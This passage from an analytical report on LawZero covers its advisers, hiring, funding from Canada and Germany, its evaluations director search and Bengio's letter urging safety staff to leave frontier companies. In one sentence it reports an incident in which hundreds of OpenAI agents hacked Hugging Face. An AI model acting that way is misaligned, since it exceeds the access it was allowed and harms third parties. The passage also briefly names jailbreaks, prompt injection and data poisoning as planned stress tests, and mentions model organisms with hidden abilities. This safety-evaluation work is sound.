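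- the founder and chief executive of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do
- the chief executive and co-founder of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems
- the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models

AISI lists Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist. The other five are academics at Berkeley, Toronto, Stanford, Université de Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal. A ninth entry is for an "Affiliated Researcher", a title that suggests closer involvement in the research.

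LawZero does not explain what the eight do. They are probably advisers, and nothing on the page suggests they are employees. Irving's research, at least, is clearly connected to the project. He helped develop AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them. Fornasiere and colleagues cite it as an earlier use of the principle behind their generator and predictor, that a trustworthy judge can make good use of arguments from an untrusted source.

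These outsiders could give LawZero the independent scientific advice that its board lacks, as long as someone asks them for it and they are free to publish an unfavourable answer. Their other jobs complicate this a little, because LawZero might want METR, Transluce or the UK institute to test Scientist AI. An organisation that did so would have to disclose that one of its senior staff appears on LawZero's team page, and ideally that person would take no part in the test.

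## Hiring and growth

Joe Castaldo reported in The Globe and Mail that LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026 and planned to have more than 100 within a year. That appears to be the latest public headcount, so it is unclear whether hiring is on schedule, but it is probably behind because most of the money for the plan was only announced in September.

At its launch in June 2025, LawZero reported having more than 15 researchers, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) gave the same figure. Castaldo's February figure isn't directly comparable because it covers all employees, including executives, lawyers and communications staff. The research team may therefore have grown much less than the two numbers suggest.

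To reach 100 people by February 2027, LawZero would have to add about six a month. In its first eight months it added about two a month at most. Ramadori, who is responsible for expansion, and Da Prato, who leads hiring, would have to triple that pace while LawZero competes for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world.

### What the money pays for

| Date | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
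| June 2025 | More than 15 researchers | About US$30 million from donors |
| August 2025 | No figure | More than US$35 million from donors in total, after a Gates Foundation grant |
| February 2026 | About 30 employees; more than 100 planned within a year | Letter of intent from Canada; more than $100 million reportedly under discussion |
| September 2026 | No figure | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |

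LawZero's first donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Bengio told Axios that their money would support the basic research for about 18 months, or until roughly December 2026. The Gates Foundation then gave a grant for AI safety benchmarks and algorithms, which LawZero (2025) said could also help with scientific research and drug discovery.

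LawZero set its staffing target before it knew its budget. When Ottawa promised its backing, LawZero could not yet say how much money it wanted from the federal government or in total, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. On 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN AI conference in Montréal, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" C$300 million from the two governments.

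The governments committed "up to" C$300 million, so LawZero could receive less. Riehl and Bengio both left out that qualification. Riehl wrote that LawZero had secured C$300 million, and Bengio wrote in his October letter to frontier company staff that the governments had "committed more than $200 million", which is about the same sum in US dollars.

Even the full amount would not all go toward hiring. LawZero told Castaldo that it spends "the vast majority" of its money on computing power. This fits its early budget of US$30 million over 18 months, which works out to US$20 million a year, or about US$670,000 for each of the 30 people it employed in February. A nonprofit would normally spend far less than that on each employee.

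Even if LawZero receives all C$300 million, heavy spending on computing could leave it with a fairly small staff. LawZero doesn't appear to have published a budget, but as an illustration, suppose it spends 80% of the money on computing and C$250,000 a year per employee, including benefits and office costs. The remaining C$60 million would support 100 people for a little over two years. If computing took 90%, the remainder would support them for just over one year.

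Spending this much on computing is reasonable for LawZero, because more theorists would not help much without a way to train and test the system. LawZero plans to build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, and it will need to hire engineers to use it.

### The Berlin office

LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin to expand its work in Europe, as Riehl and Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026*. LawZero doesn't appear to have said when the office will open, how many people will work there or what they will do.

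An office in Berlin would help LawZero hire Europeans who don't want to move to Canada. Germany presumably also wants some of its money to support jobs and expertise at home. But Bengio, who directs the science, works in Montréal, six time zones away. If the office has only a few junior researchers, they could easily become isolated. The office would probably work better with a senior scientist and its own project, such as testing the guardrail.

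### How LawZero recruits

LawZero advertises vacancies, and its general recruitment page invites researchers to "advance discovery". It also sends researchers to conferences to recruit. In a notice about one such visit, LawZero said they would "recruit top talent committed to safe-by-design AI". That group is narrower than good machine learning researchers in general, since many people who work on AI safety expect to make existing models safer and may doubt that Scientist AI will work.

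The third route is the MATS training programme, where LawZero ran its own stream in summer 2026 with Fornasiere as one of the mentors. Besides the theory and his experiments on situational awareness, he works on "model organisms", according to MATS. These are models that researchers deliberately give a property, such as a hidden ability, to test whether they can draw it out.

A MATS stream gives LawZero an easy way to find staff. Mentors can see how someone works before anyone discusses a job, and participants can decide whether they believe in the programme. It is not publicly known whether any of the summer's participants joined LawZero. The stream can't fill the hardest vacancies, because people new to the field rarely have the experience to lead a team.

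### The search for a Director of Evaluations

LawZero is hiring a Director of Evaluations, who would test whether Scientist AI is as capable and safe as its builders say. LawZero calls this "a foundational hire". The director would build a team of roughly eight to ten people within three to six months, equal to about a third of LawZero's staff in February.

The team would write tests that apply to both Scientist AI and leading companies' models, so that people could compare the results fairly. This would help address the trouble Bengio has had with existing benchmarks. The tests would cover honesty, signs that a system has goals, and how well it explains itself and reasons about causes.

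The director would also lead attacks on the guardrail, using LawZero staff and outside firms. They would try jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) and data poisoning (tampering with its training data). The guardrail would have to keep to the definition of harm it was given, block dangerous responses and explain its decisions.

LawZero wants the team to operate independently of research and product development to avoid conflicts of interest. This is the right aim, but the same advertisement asks the director to help the research and product teams with their own evaluations when needed, to "unblock and speed up" their work. An evaluator who has helped a team meet a deadline may find it harder to fail that team's product.

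The director would also publish the results and represent LawZero to grant funders, so the same person would have to find faults in Scientist AI and reassure the people who fund it. LawZero could reduce this conflict by letting the director report directly to the board and publish bad results without the presidents' approval. The advertisement includes neither commitment and doesn't name the director's manager.

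Few people could do this job. LawZero asks for at least ten years in machine learning, five of them leading technical teams, and direct experience of large-scale tests on language models or similar systems. Researchers have run such tests on powerful language models for only a few years, and many who have this experience work at the companies LawZero competes with or at organisations such as METR. The job's main attraction is probably LawZero's mission. The advertisement gives no salary, though LawZero offers at least 20 days' holiday and a retirement contribution of at least 4%.

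LawZero was still advertising the director's post in June 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has since taken it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. A director who started that January and needed six months to build the team would have little time to test the products beforehand.

### Bengio's letter to company staff

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published a letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", urging safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI companies. Besides making a moral argument, he uses the letter to recruit, telling them that LawZero and similar organisations lack time and "people like you".

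Bengio argues that working on safety inside a company does not slow the race enough to justify staying. Companies want to release the next model, and safety work sometimes conflicts with that. Their chief executives have warned about the danger for years without doing enough about it. A week earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given speeches to the UN Security Council that Bengio found very similar to his own, yet their companies were still pushing towards AI that can improve itself.

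Bengio then rejects two common justifications for the race. One is that the United States must build the technology before China does. The other is that each company must win because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate it in time.

He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He says he is not judging those who stay. At one point he asks readers only to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort, a much weaker request than the one in the headline.

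No company employee appears to have published a direct reply, but many had already chosen a different approach. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The request was persuasive largely because of their positions, and it would probably have attracted less attention if they had been former employees.

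Staying also doesn't require people to keep quiet. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, important staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Bengio makes the opposite point by quoting Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

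Events at OpenAI support both sides, showing that inside access is valuable and that a company can withdraw it overnight. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they described work that only insiders could have done. Korbak, for example, was METR's technical contact for its investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

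Researchers who leave frontier companies have choices other than LawZero. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Bengio's letter, to join METR. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. This is close to Bengio's diagnosis, but Benton chose to evaluate the companies' systems instead of building an alternative. No one is publicly known to have moved from a frontier company to LawZero in response to the letter.

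LawZero couldn't employ most of Bengio's readers. Even with 100 staff, it would have fewer than a tenth as many people as signed *Pacing the Frontier*. How good Bengio's advice is therefore depends on whether the wider safety community can use those who leave, and on who would replace them. If a company replaced a cautious researcher with a less cautious one, its models could become more dangerous.

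The letter is also hard to reconcile with Bengio's plan to persuade companies to adopt Scientist AI. Their safety staff are the people most likely to argue for it internally, and he is asking them to leave. He may think a wave of resignations would put more pressure on the companies than those people could from inside. It might, but the letter doesn't explain how LawZero would then win the companies over.

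### Independence from governments

At its launch, LawZero said that its nonprofit status would insulate it from market and government pressures. The claim about markets is fairly well supported, because LawZero has no shareholders who could demand a profitable product. It may still face commercial pressure if it starts selling products.

The claim about governments is much weaker. If LawZero received the full C$300 million, Canada and Germany would have supplied roughly 85% of all the funding it has announced. A nonprofit that depends so heavily on two funders has a strong reason to keep them happy, whatever its legal form. In his letter, Bengio makes the more modest claim that LawZero answers "to no shareholders".

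The governments also have their own aims. In February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration committing their countries to "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities", according to the Government of Canada. Both ministers appeared with Bengio when LawZero announced its funding. Solomon said investing in Scientist AI would help ensure the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms".

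LawZero, by contrast, says AI should be a global public good. The two aims can coexist for a long time, because a safe system built in Montréal would serve both. They would conflict if a government wanted its own companies to have the guardrail first, or LawZero to withhold a method from a rival country. Canada has committed about C$240 million to Cohere, which LawZero has named as a possible partner. An unfavourable evaluation of Cohere's models would embarrass the Canadian government, which funds both organisations.

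There are reasons not to worry too much about government funding. Two governments are harder to please than one, but neither can easily dictate terms alone. Governments can also pay for more computing than most philanthropists would, and they don't need a quick profit. Accepting public money fits Bengio's support for government control of the most advanced AI, even if it makes LawZero's original claim harder to defend.

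Important terms do not appear to be public, including how much each country will pay, when it will pay, and whether it can stop paying if LawZero misses a target. It is also unclear who will own the results and whether LawZero can publish findings that either government dislikes. LawZero doesn't appear to have explained how it will stay independent of its new funders, beyond pointing to its nonprofit status. Publishing the agreements would be the simplest way to answer these questions.

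As LawZero grows, it will have much more to lose if a new government withdraws its support. A laboratory with 30 employees could survive a lost grant by cutting its computing budget and asking its donors for help. That would be harder for one with 100 employees, an office in Berlin and a data centre contract. Bengio wrote in October that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more". If much of that also comes from governments, LawZero will need protections that its nonprofit status cannot provide.
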